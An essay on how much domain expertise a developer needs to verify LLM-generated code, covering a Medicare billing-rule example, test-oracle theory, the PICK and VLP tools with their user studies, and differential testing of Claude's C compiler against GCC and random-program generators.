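# How much domain expertise a developer needs to verify code written by large language models

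## What it takes to verify code, and what a developer may not know

Verifying a program means checking that it does what the people who rely on it need. Programmers mostly do this by running the program on inputs they choose and looking at the output, or by asking a colleague to read the code. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write working programs from a description in ordinary language, which has changed how long writing code takes relative to checking it. Ronacher (2026) points out in *The Final Bottleneck* that writing used to be the slower of the two. In February 2026, the OpenClaw project had more than 2,500 proposed changes open.

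Developers who generate code with a model may also know less about its subject than those who write it by hand. The software developer Aaron Brethorst uses payroll as an example in the essay *Domain Expertise Has Always Been the Real Moat* (2026). Anyone who wrote a payroll system by hand first had to learn about garnishments, pre-tax deductions and what happens when a pay rate changes in the middle of a pay period. The code was then "a transcription of that understanding". Programmers have always worked in fields they didn't train in, but writing the program forced them to learn a good deal about the field. A developer who asks a model for a payroll system, a compiler or an encryption routine can skip that learning and still get code that runs.

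### Two people and one billing program

Brethorst imagines two people using such a tool. One is a domain expert with no software background, such as a dispatcher, an actuary or a clinical coder (someone who turns medical treatments into billing codes). This person can't read an error message, but can see at a glance that a shift is illegal for any driver to work, or that an insurer would never pay a certain claim. The other is a strong engineer with no experience in the field. If the engineer works on clinical billing, the model will produce a rule that compiles, "passes the tests the engineer thought to write", and is wrong in a way that costs money.

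A real billing rule makes the example concrete. American physical therapists charge for many treatments in units of 15 minutes. For Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, the official manual, as Wyn Staheli of the company innoviHealth quotes it, allows one unit for 8 to 22 minutes of a single treatment and two units for 23 to 37. If the patient has several treatments in a day, Medicare wants all the minutes added up first, as UTHealth Houston's *Calculating Time* explains. The same guide also gives a different rule, from the manual of CPT, the standard American list of procedure codes: a treatment earns its unit once it passes the midpoint of its stated time. Applied to each treatment separately, that rule makes 8 minutes enough for a 15-minute unit. In the programming language Python, the two ways of counting look like this:

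```
units = sum((m + 7) // 15 for m in minutes)   # each treatment separately
units = (sum(minutes) + 7) // 15              # the day's total
```

The double slash divides and drops the remainder. The two lines give the same answer on any day with one treatment. But on a day with 8 minutes of exercise and 8 minutes of manual therapy, the upper line gives two units, which is overbilling for a Medicare patient, and the lower line gives one.

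Suppose the model wrote the upper line. A clerk who has billed Medicare for ten years sees a "2" next to sixteen minutes and objects, but has no idea where the error is in the program. The engineer reads the line, finds it short and clean, and tests it with 7, 8, 22 and 23 minutes of a single treatment, which are good values to try because they are at the edges of the rule. The results are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which are all correct, so the engineer accepts the code and the clinic starts overbilling.

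Brethorst's account probably overstates a little what the expert would notice. The clerk catches the fault only if the screen happens to show a day with two short treatments, and can't tell what the program does with a missing entry or whether it copies patients' names into a file that anyone can open. The account is also slightly unfair to the engineer. Medicare's rule is public and takes a few minutes to read, but the engineer has no reason to suspect that there is a special rule for several treatments in one day. Some domain knowledge does take ten years to acquire, but some is a single fact that a developer could use at once if somebody mentioned it. How much expertise the developer needs depends largely on which kind the program requires.

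### Three questions and three kinds of knowledge

Asking whether a program is correct runs together three questions, and a program can fail on any one of them while passing the others.

- Is the request right? A developer who asks for the midpoint rule and uses the result for Medicare claims gets exactly what they asked for. Comparing the code with the request will never reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in the request.
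- Does the code do what the developer asked for? If the developer asks for Medicare's rule by name and the model writes the upper line anyway, the request is fine and the code is wrong. Anyone with the manual, a calculator and some patience can discover this.
- Will it keep doing so on inputs nobody tried? A program has to give an answer for every possible input, and a tester sees a handful of them. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the standard remark about this decades ago: testing can show that bugs are present, never that they are absent.

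The knowledge needed to answer these questions also comes in three kinds. Programming knowledge lets someone say what the upper line computes, or guess that an empty list will cause problems later. Domain knowledge includes knowing that Medicare adds up the day's minutes. It is nearly indispensable for judging whether the request is correct, but matters less once someone has written a correct request.

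People tend to treat knowledge of testing as part of programming, so it is easy to overlook. A 2008 paper by the computer scientist William Howden gives an example of how much it can do by itself. A program reads a file of transactions, sorted by account, and must output one total for each account that has financial transactions. The program has a fault. If an account's last record is non-financial, the program does not detect that the account has ended, and carries the unfinished total over into the next account. To test the program, a generator produces every possible small file, with up to three accounts of one to three records each, and counts the accounts in each file that contain a financial record. Howden's check compares that count with the number of totals the program outputs, without working out what any total should be. When the fault occurs, a total is missing and the two numbers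 differ.

A tester can think of that check without knowing accounting and doesn't have to read the program. They have to ask what must be true of the output, even when they can't say what the output should be. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) similarly says that the key skill in using coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks by themselves, is to instruct them confidently and then verify their work confidently. He adds that reading every line is only one way to verify it.

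A few terms make it possible to be more exact. The examples all come from the billing program.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A statement, formal or informal, of what the code must do | "Add up the day's minutes; 8 to 22 make one unit, 23 to 37 make two, and so on" |
| Test | A run of the program on a chosen input, with a judgement of the output | Enter 8 and 8, expect 1 |
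| Oracle | Anything that can say whether an output is correct for a given input | The experienced clerk, or the Medicare manual and a calculator |
| Property | A statement that must hold for every input | "Adding minutes never lowers the number of units" |
| Detection rate | The probability that a check rejects code that is in fact wrong | About 25% for one random day with two treatments |
| False acceptance | Passing code that is in fact wrong | The engineer approves the upper line after four correct answers |

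The 25% figure assumes that each of the two treatments lasts a whole number of minutes from 8 to 22, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible days, all equally likely. The faulty line returns two units for every one of them. Under Medicare's rule, the correct answer is one unit when the total is 22 minutes or less (28 of the days) and three units when the total is 38 or more (another 28). Testing one random day therefore exposes the fault with probability 56/225, if the person checking the result knows the right answer. Testing days with only one treatment never exposes this fault, however many the engineer tries.

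The property in the table has the same weakness, because both lines of code satisfy it. The property "Moving minutes from one treatment to another never changes the number of units" would expose the faulty line, which gives one unit for 16 minutes of exercise but two if those minutes are split evenly between two treatments. But only someone who already knows that Medicare adds up the minutes would think to write it.

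### The oracle problem

A computer can generate millions of test inputs overnight, but testing is limited by the need to judge whether each output is correct. Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978 for whatever supplies this judgement, and researchers call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem.

In the later paper, Howden defines a complete oracle as one that takes an input X and an output Y and returns "valid" if Y is correct for X and "invalid" if it is not. Such oracles are rare, and building one can amount to writing the whole program a second time. Incomplete oracles are much easier to obtain. A necessity oracle can recognise some wrong outputs, a sufficiency oracle can recognise some right ones, and both return "unknown" otherwise. Howden illustrates them with a program that merges two sorted files, using checks that don't specify how to do the merging. If the length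 of the merged file differs from the sum of the input lengths, the output is certainly wrong, though an output of the right length may still be wrong. If one input file is empty and the output is identical to the other, the output is certainly right.

The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker thought it often unrealistic to assume, as textbooks did, that testers have an oracle, a way to tell right output from wrong. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), she called a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if the tester would need an extraordinary amount of time to determine whether the output is correct. The clearest case is a program written "in order to determine the answer in the first place", as Barr, Harman and colleagues quote her in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. Weyuker also described testers who, because of a misconception, compare the output with a specification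 that differs from the real one.

This last case fits the developer in an unfamiliar field better than Brethorst's phrase that the engineer "has no oracle". The engineer with the billing program has an oracle, the midpoint rule, but it is the wrong one for Medicare, and to the engineer it feels the same as having the right one. The definition of a non-testable program also mentions the tester, so whether a program is testable depends partly on who is testing it. The clerk can easily test the billing function, and so can the engineer soon after someone mentions the Medicare manual. But a program that computes an unknown physical quantity is hard for anyone to test, including physicists.

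Barr and colleagues compare every oracle with an ideal they call the ground truth, which always gives the right answer and which nobody has except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if every behaviour it accepts is correct, so an unsound oracle produces false acceptances. It is complete if it accepts every correct behaviour, so an incomplete oracle produces false alarms. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* concludes from these two errors that an oracle is best seen as a fallible aid to a decision. False alarms can be hard to resolve for a developer who doesn't know the domain, because deciding whether the check or the program is wrong can take the same knowledge the check was supposed to replace.

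Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle comes from. In 317 of them, it comes from a written specification. In 245, researchers derive it from something else that already exists, such as documentation or another version of the program. Another 76 rely on signs of failure that need no specification, such as a crash. The remaining 56 deal with having no automatic oracle, where the last resort is a person who knows the informal expectations and the facts of the domain. A developer with code from an unfamiliar field lacks such a person, so the other sources matter much more. They let the developer use domain knowledge that somebody else has already put into a document or a program, or manage without it. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) returns to the problem for the same reason, and its opening points to non-experts who rely on AI-generated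 code they cannot reliably validate.

An LLM can also act as the oracle, but *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) notes that when a model generates the judgement along with the input, the judgement can be wrong. If the model that wrote the upper line also writes its tests, they may well include "8 and 8 make 2".

### When checking is easier than writing

Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the examples of a sudoku and a website like Instagram. Solving a sudoku means trying digits and undoing the ones that fail. *The P vs NP problem* describes checking a finished grid by scanning each row, column and three-by-three box for the digits 1 to 9, which takes 27 quick looks. Instagram took a team of engineers years to write, but an ordinary person can quickly see whether it works. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026)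 includes coding in general among the tasks that are easier to check than to do, because one can compile the code and run it.

That last step seems unjustified, because the faulty billing function compiles and runs. Sudoku is easy to check because its whole specification fits into a sentence that the person checking already knows. The website is easy to check because its visitors know what they want from it and can judge the visible parts by looking, though looking won't reveal whether a stranger can open private messages. In both cases the person checking already has the oracle, meaning a way to tell whether the result is correct, and without it much of the advantage is lost.

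A program is also harder to check than a single sudoku grid, because it has to be right on inputs that nobody has seen yet. When outputs are easy to check, the program can check them itself, though people don't always take advantage of this. A sudoku program can check every grid before printing it, and then it never prints a wrong one, even if the solving code has faults. The billing function can't be checked as easily, since the obvious way to check a number of units is to calculate it again.

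Wei names other tasks where checking takes about as much work as doing, including some data-processing scripts and the addition of two 900-digit numbers. The addition does have a quick partial check, called casting out nines. It replaces each number with the remainder left when its digit sum is divided by 9. If the answer is right, the remainders of the two original numbers add up to the answer's remainder, after subtracting 9 if their sum is 9 or more. This check catches roughly eight out of nine random wrong answers, but passing it does not prove an answer right, so it is a necessity oracle in Howden's sense.

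A developer may be unable to check a simulation result, such as the drag on a wing that nobody has built, by looking at it or redoing the arithmetic. The developer can then judge only whether the value is plausible, and even that requires knowing what drag values wings tend to have.

### The question and the order of the work

How much of a domain a developer must know before they can safely accept code written for it can differ from one check to the next. Ten minutes with an expert, a published rule, or an older program that people already trust might supply the knowledge the developer lacks. This section takes the checks in the order a developer would meet them.

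The developer first settles what the code should do by judging concrete examples, because a mistake in the request carries over into every later check. Next the developer looks for a trusted program or an existing set of tests to compare the code against, and chooses which inputs to run and how many. Where nobody knows the right answers, the developer has to rely on partial checks. Security flaws need a separate check, since code can give correct answers and still let an attacker in. Finally, the developer can read the code, along with the tests and explanations the model supplied, or have a computer check a proof that the code meets a formal specification.

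## Settling what the code should do by judging examples

A request in ordinary English usually fits several programs. A language model writes one of them, and the user may never learn that others were possible. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied roughly 200 bugs from each of two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 148 difficult Python tasks. More than four fifths were mistakes that a reader could recognise from a plain English account of what the code does. Of these, 43.6% to 46.7% arose because the request left something open. For instance, the code dropped records the user expected to keep, or returned a default value where the user wanted an error. Yuan and colleagues counted missing domain background separately, so the share of bugs caused by something nobody wrote down is probably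 higher.

Better models will make fewer mistakes, but only the user can answer some questions about what the code should do. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a regular expression (regex), a pattern that describes which strings of text to accept, for the countries of "North America". The user has to decide whether to include the Caribbean.

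They also requested a regex from GPT-5 to check that a string is a valid date in the form dd-mm-yyyy. The model returned this:

```
^(0[1-9]|1[0-2])-(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])-(\d{4})$
```

The first bracket allows 01 to 12 and the next allows 01 to 31, so the pattern wrongly expects the month before the day and rejects 31-12-2025. A follow-up request for a version that also rules out impossible dates produced five lines of symbols that a developer probably can't check by reading. That version accepts "15" as a complete date because a pair of brackets is missing around the possible days.

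An example makes both faults obvious, though they are hard to see in the regex notation. Almost anyone, including people who have never seen a regex, can tell whether "15" is a date in the form dd-mm-yyyy.

### How PICK works

Prasad and colleagues built a tool called PICK (Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout) based on this observation. They have released the regex version as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code.

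1. The user describes the pattern in words, and a language model writes several candidate expressions, typically about four. The candidates can also come from different models, or from deliberate changes to one expression that reproduce mistakes people are known to make.
2. PICK groups together any candidates that accept exactly the same strings.
3. It computes strings on which the remaining candidates disagree, and shows the user two at a time.
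4. The user accepts or rejects each string, or marks it "unsure".
5. Accepting a string gives an upvote to every candidate that matches it and a downvote to every candidate that doesn't. Rejecting a string gives a downvote to every candidate that matches it, but no upvote to the others, so a candidate can't win merely because the user disliked the rest. "Unsure" changes nothing.
6. A candidate with two downvotes drops out. The run ends when a single candidate remains and has at least one upvote, or when none remain.

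Most of the work is finding distinguishing inputs, which are strings that one candidate accepts and another rejects. If L(A) is the set of all strings that candidate A accepts, then L(A) \ L(B) is the set of strings that A accepts and B rejects. PICK computes both L(A) \ L(B) and L(B) \ L(A) and takes a sample from each. If B accepts everything that A does and more, L(A) \ L(B) is empty, so PICK shows one string that both accept and one that only B accepts. None of these steps requires knowing which candidate is right.

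Prasad and colleagues describe a run for the request "Unix filepaths", the strings that tell a computer where to find a file. The model wrote four candidates, R1 to R4, and the table shows the running totals after each verdict.

| Round | String and verdict | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `/a/a` accepted | 1 up, 0 down | 0 up, 1 down | 0 up, 1 down | 1 up, 0 down |
| 1 | `../a/` accepted | 1 up, 1 down | 1 up, 1 down | 0 up, 2 down (out) | 2 up, 0 down |
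| 2 | `/a` accepted | 2 up, 1 down | 1 up, 2 down (out) | 0 up, 3 down (out) | 3 up, 0 down |
| 2 | `//` rejected | 2 up, 2 down (out) | 1 up, 2 down (out) | 0 up, 3 down (out) | 3 up, 0 down |

R1 and R4 match `/a/a`, while R2 and R3 don't. When the user accepts `../a/`, R3 gets its second downvote and drops out. In the next round, R2 drops out when the user accepts `/a`, and R1 drops out when the user rejects `//`. R4 remains with three upvotes and no downvotes, and the user never had to read it. PICK keeps counting votes on R3 after it drops out, because the user can change an earlier verdict and bring it back.

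The final verdict in this run is debatable. Linux treats `//` as `/`, the top directory, and a user who knows that might well accept it. R4 would then have a downvote, R1 would stay in, and the run would continue.

Sometimes no candidate survives. The user may have misclicked or may want inconsistent things, or the model may not have written a correct candidate. PICK can't identify the cause, but the user at least knows that something is wrong. They can then reword the request, and PICK applies all their earlier verdicts to the new candidates.

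PICK uses a threshold of two downvotes because, in pilot studies with a threshold of one, many participants eliminated every candidate. But two candidates may differ on only one string. For example, the regex `a*` accepts any number of a's, including none, while `a+` accepts one or more, so they differ only on the empty string. PICK lowers the threshold in such cases because the run would otherwise never end.

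Programming by example is a much older idea, in which the user supplies inputs with the outputs they want and the computer searches for a program that fits. Prasad and colleagues regard REGAE, which does this for regexes, as the closest relative of their own system. REGAE can also generate strings that distinguish two regexes, but the user has to request them and look at the regexes along the way. Users of systems like this mostly have to think of informative examples themselves. This is harder than judging a string that somebody else has chosen, because the examples that would expose a misunderstanding tend to be ones the user hasn't thought of.

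### Regexes and access-control policies

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on people recruited through the online platform Prolific, with 50 participants in each condition. All had some programming experience, and those in the regex study had at least seen regexes before. A control group read a description and chose from a list of candidates, or could say that none was correct or that they were unsure. The other two groups judged examples with PICK, and only one of them could also see the candidates.

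The second study used access-control policies, which are rules about who may do what to which resource. One policy governed who could view and grade students' assignments. Each case was a single request, such as a teaching assistant wanting to grade a submitted assignment. Such policies are easy to misread because one person can have two roles, such as a teaching assistant who is also a student. For each policy, the participants had a correct candidate, one that allowed too much, one that allowed too little, and one that allowed too much in some cases and too little in others.

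| Problem | Control: chose from the list | PICK, candidates visible | PICK, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regex: words with a "b" in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Regex: 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Regex: valid dates (no candidate correct) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Regex: variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy: accounting | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Policy: grading | 46% | 68% | 66% |
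| Policy: technology | 46% | 60% | 64% |

The figures are the percentages of participants who ended with the right answer. On the "b" words, the dates and the accounting policy, both PICK groups did significantly better than the control group. On the times and the grading policy, only one did, and on the variable names and the technology policy, neither did. Seeing the candidates made no significant difference on any problem.

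Even among the 13 members of the control group who said they regularly used or wrote regexes, none solved both the "b" words and the dates. The most common wrong answer for the "b" words, chosen by 19 of the 50, was a regex that accepts only words with an even number of letters. The word "aba" is enough to show the error. It should pass because it has a "b" in its only even position, but the regex rejects it.

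Judging examples helped less with variable names. The description allowed names that start with a letter or an underscore, followed by any number of letters, digits or underscores. One wrong candidate differs from the correct one only on names made only of underscores. `_` is valid under the description, but it looks odd, and a participant who goes by what variable names usually look like will reject it. This may be partly why PICK improved accuracy so little here, though the study doesn't establish that.

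The large improvement on the date task probably overstates PICK's benefit. The right answer there was to reject every candidate, which people using PICK do more often anyway. In the policy study, where rejecting every candidate was always a mistake, they were two to four times as likely as the control group to do it. Some of the 70% and 66% may therefore have reached the right outcome through wrong verdicts. Still, rejecting every candidate is a safer mistake than picking a wrong one, as 32 of the 50 control participants did on the date task.

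Even with PICK, 16% to 42% of participants got the answer wrong, depending on the problem. Participants were paid a few dollars and had no use for the result, so a developer who needs the code might do better. But the conditions were also easy, because participants could judge every example from the description, without knowing anything about accounting.

### Temporal logic without training

The third study went further and used a notation that most participants had presumably never seen. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses statements about how things change over time, and engineers use it to specify hardware, software and the behaviour of robots. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, a sequence of states that goes on forever. Besides the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written `->`), it has four main operators:

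- `G(x)`: x holds in every state from now on.
- `F(x)`: x holds in at least one state, now or later.
- `X(x)`: x holds in the next state.
- `x U y`: y holds at some point, and x holds until then.

People with training often get LTL formulas wrong. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested researchers who had worked with LTL and two groups of students in an applied logic course. When translating English sentences into formulas, the students got 47% of their answers wrong and the researchers 28%. Error rates were lower for reading formulas, between 15% and 24%. The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out a `G`.

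One of their sentences, which Prasad and colleagues reused, is about a panel of coloured lights: whenever the red light is on, the blue light is on then or later. The correct formula is `G(r -> F(b))`. Without the `G`, the formula `r -> F(b)` restricts only what happens if red is on in the first state. It therefore accepts a trace in which all the lights are off at first, then red comes on and stays on, and blue never comes on. Anyone who understands the English sentence can see that this trace should be rejected.

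Prasad and colleagues gave three such problems to 50 Prolific participants who were familiar with Boolean logic but not expected to know LTL. Trained people had written the candidate formulas, including the correct ones, in earlier studies. The participants saw only traces, drawn as pictures of lights, and not the formulas themselves. They reached the correct formula in 84 of 150 attempts, or 56.0%. Trained participants scored 43.3% in the data from Greenman and colleagues and 44.0% in a 2024 study by an overlapping group of researchers. A statistical test showed that the novices did no worse overall, within a margin of ten percentage points.

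Most of the advantage came from one problem, "red is on in exactly one state", where the novices' odds of success were about six times those of the trained groups. But in the data released with the paper, *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages (Artifact)* (2026), the novices' odds on the sentence about red and blue were about half those of the 2022 participants, though chance could explain the gap (p = 0.07).

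The two groups also had different tasks. The trained participants wrote formulas from scratch, while the novices chose indirectly from three to nine candidate formulas that always included a correct one. The result suggests that someone who understands the English sentence can do without the notation, as long as the right formula is among the candidates. It doesn't show that novices with a tool understand LTL as well as trained people do. Participants who succeeded did a moderate amount of work, giving a median of 8 verdicts for the problem with three candidates, 16 for the one with seven and 14 for the one with nine.

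### What the notation and the cases must be like

PICK needs a notation in which a computer can decide whether two candidates mean the same thing, work out where they differ, and produce examples of the difference. Regexes and LTL allow this. Access-control policies do too, if one limits the number of people and resources to consider.

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs in an ordinary language like Python, whether the two always give the same output. A developer can still look for disagreements by running both programs on many inputs. The two billing formulas from the previous section disagree on about a quarter of days with two short treatments, so ten such days picked at random will include at least one disagreement about 94% of the time. If the search finds no disagreement, the programs may still differ on an input the developer didn't try.

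The cases must also be easy to judge. A long program does not necessarily make them harder, because a policy of several hundred lines still produces cases of the form "may this person do this to that document?" The results of queries in SQL, the standard language for databases, are harder to judge. To check an average, for example, the user may have to calculate it from the underlying table. Prasad and colleagues left SQL out partly for this reason, and note that users of APEL, an earlier tool that handled SQL, had difficulty judging such results even on small databases.

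Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, argue for replacing concrete cases with multiple-choice questions about behaviour in general. If a table has several rows for the same user, for example, should the program return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original row? Their tool, Socrates, looks for a situation in which many candidate programs behave differently and groups the programs by what they do in it. Each group becomes one answer. The tool favours groups of similar size, measured by the share of candidates that even the least helpful answer would eliminate:

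1 − (size of the largest group ÷ number of candidates)

With twelve candidates in three groups of four, any answer eliminates eight of them. With groups of ten, one and one, the user's answer might eliminate only two.

Barnaby and colleagues tested this on 18 computer science students, who worked with tables, nested data and images. The students answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 64.1% of the questions that required them to give the correct output for a concrete input, as older tools do. The lower score may not apply to PICK, which needs only a yes or a no, because the older tools had the students produce an answer, for instance by typing out a whole table. Concrete cases are probably fine for short strings and single requests, but a question about the general behaviour seems better for large tables or crowded photographs.

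### When the user doesn't know the verdict

The participants in all these studies had enough information to judge the cases correctly, but a developer in an unfamiliar field often doesn't. Suppose the engineer with the billing program uses a tool with PICK's voting rules, and each case is a day's treatments with a proposed number of units. The model has written three candidates. A rounds each treatment separately, B adds up the day's minutes before rounding, and C adds up the minutes but counts only complete blocks of 15.

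The tool first proposes one unit for a single 8-minute treatment, then two units for a single 23-minute treatment. The engineer knows that both are right and accepts them. C gives 0 and 1, so it has two downvotes and is eliminated. A and B have two upvotes each, so the tool looks for days on which they differ. It proposes two units for 8 minutes of exercise and 8 minutes of manual therapy. The engineer remembers that 8 minutes count as a unit and accepts, then accepts two units for 10 minutes of each for the same reason. B now has two downvotes and is eliminated too. This leaves A, the program that overbills Medicare, with four upvotes and no downvotes.

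The two-downvote rule works well against slips, but it doesn't protect against a missing fact. If the engineer judged each case correctly with probability p, independently of the others, B would beat A with probability p²(3 − 2p), which is about 97% for p = 0.9. But an engineer who is missing a fact reaches the same wrong verdict every time, and judging more cases of the same kind only makes them more confident in it.

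The result is much better if the engineer clicks "unsure". Neither candidate gets a vote, and the engineer can ask the billing clerk whether 8 minutes of exercise and 8 minutes of manual therapy make one unit or two, which the clerk can answer in seconds. Because A and B disagree, the engineer now has a reason to suspect that such days have a special rule. A multiple-choice question like those Socrates generates might make this even clearer, since it would name the two options, rounding each treatment or adding up the minutes first, and the engineer could look up which one Medicare uses.

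This works only if the model wrote both A and B. If every candidate rounds the treatments separately, they all produce 8 and 8, and comparing their outputs won't reveal the issue. Using several models makes this less likely, but they may all make the same mistake.

### Checking a readable account of the code

Yuan and colleagues' method, verifiable literate programming (VLP), translates generated Python code into a structured English description for the user to check. The translation mostly follows fixed rules, so that the description keeps the code's conditions, loops and calculations. A language model writes short phrases for things like library calls, which fixed rules would leave unreadable. A model then compares the description with the original request and highlights lines that may not match, each with a question for the user. The user can accept the suggested change, keep the line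 as it is, or explain what they want, and VLP repairs the code accordingly. Finally, VLP runs automatic checks, including a search for inputs that break the properties the user has approved.

Unlike PICK, VLP works on ordinary Python, but the user has to judge how the program gets its results. For the faulty billing program, the account would contain something like "units is the sum of (m + 7) // 15 for each m in minutes". A clerk who would immediately object to a "2" next to sixteen minutes could easily miss the error in that line unless the model highlights it, which it will probably do only if it can identify the difference from Medicare's rule.

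On two sets of programming tasks and with two models, VLP raised the share of programs that passed all the tests from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%. The users in this evaluation were simulated by a language model that had the correct solution in front of it, so the results are weak evidence about users who don't know the answers. Yuan and colleagues also ran a study with eight people, four of whom had little programming experience. Each person did eight tasks using four methods, which makes only 16 attempts per method. VLP's pass rate was between its results with simulated users for the two models. Participants rated it highest for finding problems and understanding the code, though it slowed them down on short tasks.

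VLP had more trouble with tasks based on finance papers. The code often had errors such as look-ahead bias, where a trading strategy uses information that nobody would have had at the time. Yuan and colleagues say that VLP isn't designed to find mismatches that neither the request nor the model's own knowledge covers. VLP also generated more questions on these tasks, an average of 86 per program with GPT-5.4, compared with about 9 on the general programming tasks. Just over half of the 86 pointed to something in the code that needed changing, and a developer with no background in finance would have to work out which ones.

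## Testing against a trusted program or an existing test suite

A developer who can't tell whether an output is right may be able to compare it with the output of a program that already does the job. Suppose the clinic in the billing example has used an older program for years, and Medicare has never objected to its bills. The engineer can run both programs on last year's treatments and look at the days where the results differ. For 8 minutes of exercise and 8 minutes of manual therapy, the old program returns one unit and the new one two. The engineer may not know why, but can now ask the clerk about a specific day.

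Programmers call this differential testing and call the trusted program the reference program. The method only works if both programs are supposed to do the same thing. If the clinic had used the older program for private insurers that follow the CPT rule, that program would also return two units, and the engineer would see no difference.

Developers can also test the code against a public test suite, which is a collection of inputs with their correct outputs. They can run the suite without the knowledge of the field they would need to write it. However, a suite tests only the inputs it includes, whereas a trusted program gives an answer for any input.

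### Claude's C Compiler

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C in early 2026. Sixteen copies of the model worked in parallel for two weeks, without internet access, and produced 100,000 lines of Rust code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three families of processors, and it can also build the database SQLite and the game Doom.

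Carlini specified a few points of the design and left the rest to Claude. Most of the human effort went into the tests, because a model working alone will solve whatever problem the tests define, even if it is the wrong one. Carlini collected existing compiler test suites, including the "torture" suite of GCC, a long-trusted free C compiler. According to Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, each of the project's own tests pairs a small C program with its expected output and exit code. Claude's compiler eventually passed 99% of the tests in most suites.

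The suites were less useful for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A suite has hundreds of separate tests, so each copy of Claude could work on a different failure. The kernel is one huge program, and all sixteen copies kept running into the same fault and overwriting each other's repairs. Carlini solved this by using GCC as the reference:

1. A script compiles most of the kernel's files with GCC, choosing them at random, and the rest with Claude's compiler.
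2. It combines the results into one kernel and checks whether the kernel works.
3. If it works, the fault is probably not in the files that Claude's compiler handled.
4. If it doesn't, the script recompiles some of those files with GCC and tries again.

If one file out of 1,000 is responsible and each attempt halves the number of possible files, ten attempts are enough to find it. Some failures occurred only when Claude's compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair, so Carlini also had to search for pairs. The search required checking only whether the kernel worked, so nobody had to know the correct machine instructions for any file.

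These results still don't show that the compiler is correct. The only human-written paragraph in the project's description advises against using the code because nobody has validated it.

### Testing the compiler with random programs

John Regehr (2026), a computer scientist whose group builds tools for testing compilers, wondered how wrong Claude's compiler was. Two of the group's tools, Csmith and YARPGen, generate random C programs to find miscompilations, where the compiler accepts a valid program but silently produces instructions that do something else. YARPGen computes what each program should print while generating it. Csmith doesn't, so the tester compiles each program with two compilers and compares what the two versions print.

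Somebody had already posted a first attempt on GitHub, in which Claude's compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr then ran YARPGen in a loop. Whenever a program failed, the tool C-Vise shrank it to a few lines that still failed, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex used the short version to repair the compiler. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 YARPGen programs ran overnight without a miscompilation. About 200,000 Csmith programs then did the same, although Regehr had used only YARPGen to find the faults.

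Here is one of the shortened programs, with several lines reworded but the same calculation:

```
#include <stdio.h>

unsigned a = 3357492005;
int b;
unsigned long long total;

void combine(long long *t, int v) { *t = *t ^ v; }

int main(void) {
  b = a / 3L;
  combine(&total, b);
  printf("%llu\n", total);
}
```

- The first line makes the printing function `printf` available.
- `a` is a 32-bit whole number that can't be negative, so it can go up to 4,294,967,295.
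- `b` is a 32-bit number that can be negative, so it can only go up to 2,147,483,647.
- `total` is a 64-bit number that can't be negative. C sets it to 0 because the program gives it no starting value.
- `combine` merges `v` into `total` using the operation XOR (written `^`), which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Since `total` is 0, the result is simply `v`.
- `main` is where the program starts. The `L` in its first line marks the 3 as a 64-bit number, so C converts `a` to 64 bits as well before dividing. The answer is 1,119,164,001 with a remainder of 2, which C drops. The result fits into `b`.
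- The last two lines copy that number into `total` and print it.

The program should therefore print 1119164001. But `a` is too large for a 32-bit number that can be negative, so a compiler that mixes up the two types might read the same 32 bits as −937,475,291. The program would then print 18446744073397059853. Several of the 11 repairs fix this kind of confusion. In one, the compiler had treated many numbers of `a`'s type as if they would always fit into `b`'s type, so it used a shortcut for division that isn't valid for large values.

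Regehr says most of these are mistakes one would make by writing a compiler without reading the C standard closely, and doesn't think the group ever found a similar one in GCC. Yet someone who has never read the standard can see that this program fails by doing the division on a calculator, or by compiling the program with GCC and comparing the results.

Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, later wrote that Claude's compiler had 34 miscompilation bugs "within easy reach" after passing GCC's torture suite. The post doesn't explain how this number relates to the earlier 11. The numbers may differ because the 11 are repairs, each of which can remove several bugs, or because more testing found more bugs. Compiler bug counts often depend on what is counted. For example, SemiAnalysis' *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit* reports that coding agents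 found 40 programs in three days that NVIDIA's compiler ptxas miscompiled, but notes that some of them probably share a cause.

### What Regehr knew and what the tools supplied

Regehr isn't a Rust programmer and didn't try to understand the compiler's code. Codex received only the shortened programs and access to two good compilers, GCC and LLVM. But Regehr knows C and compiler testing extremely well. Much of that knowledge is built into Csmith and YARPGen, which anyone can download, but Regehr also needed some of it during the work.

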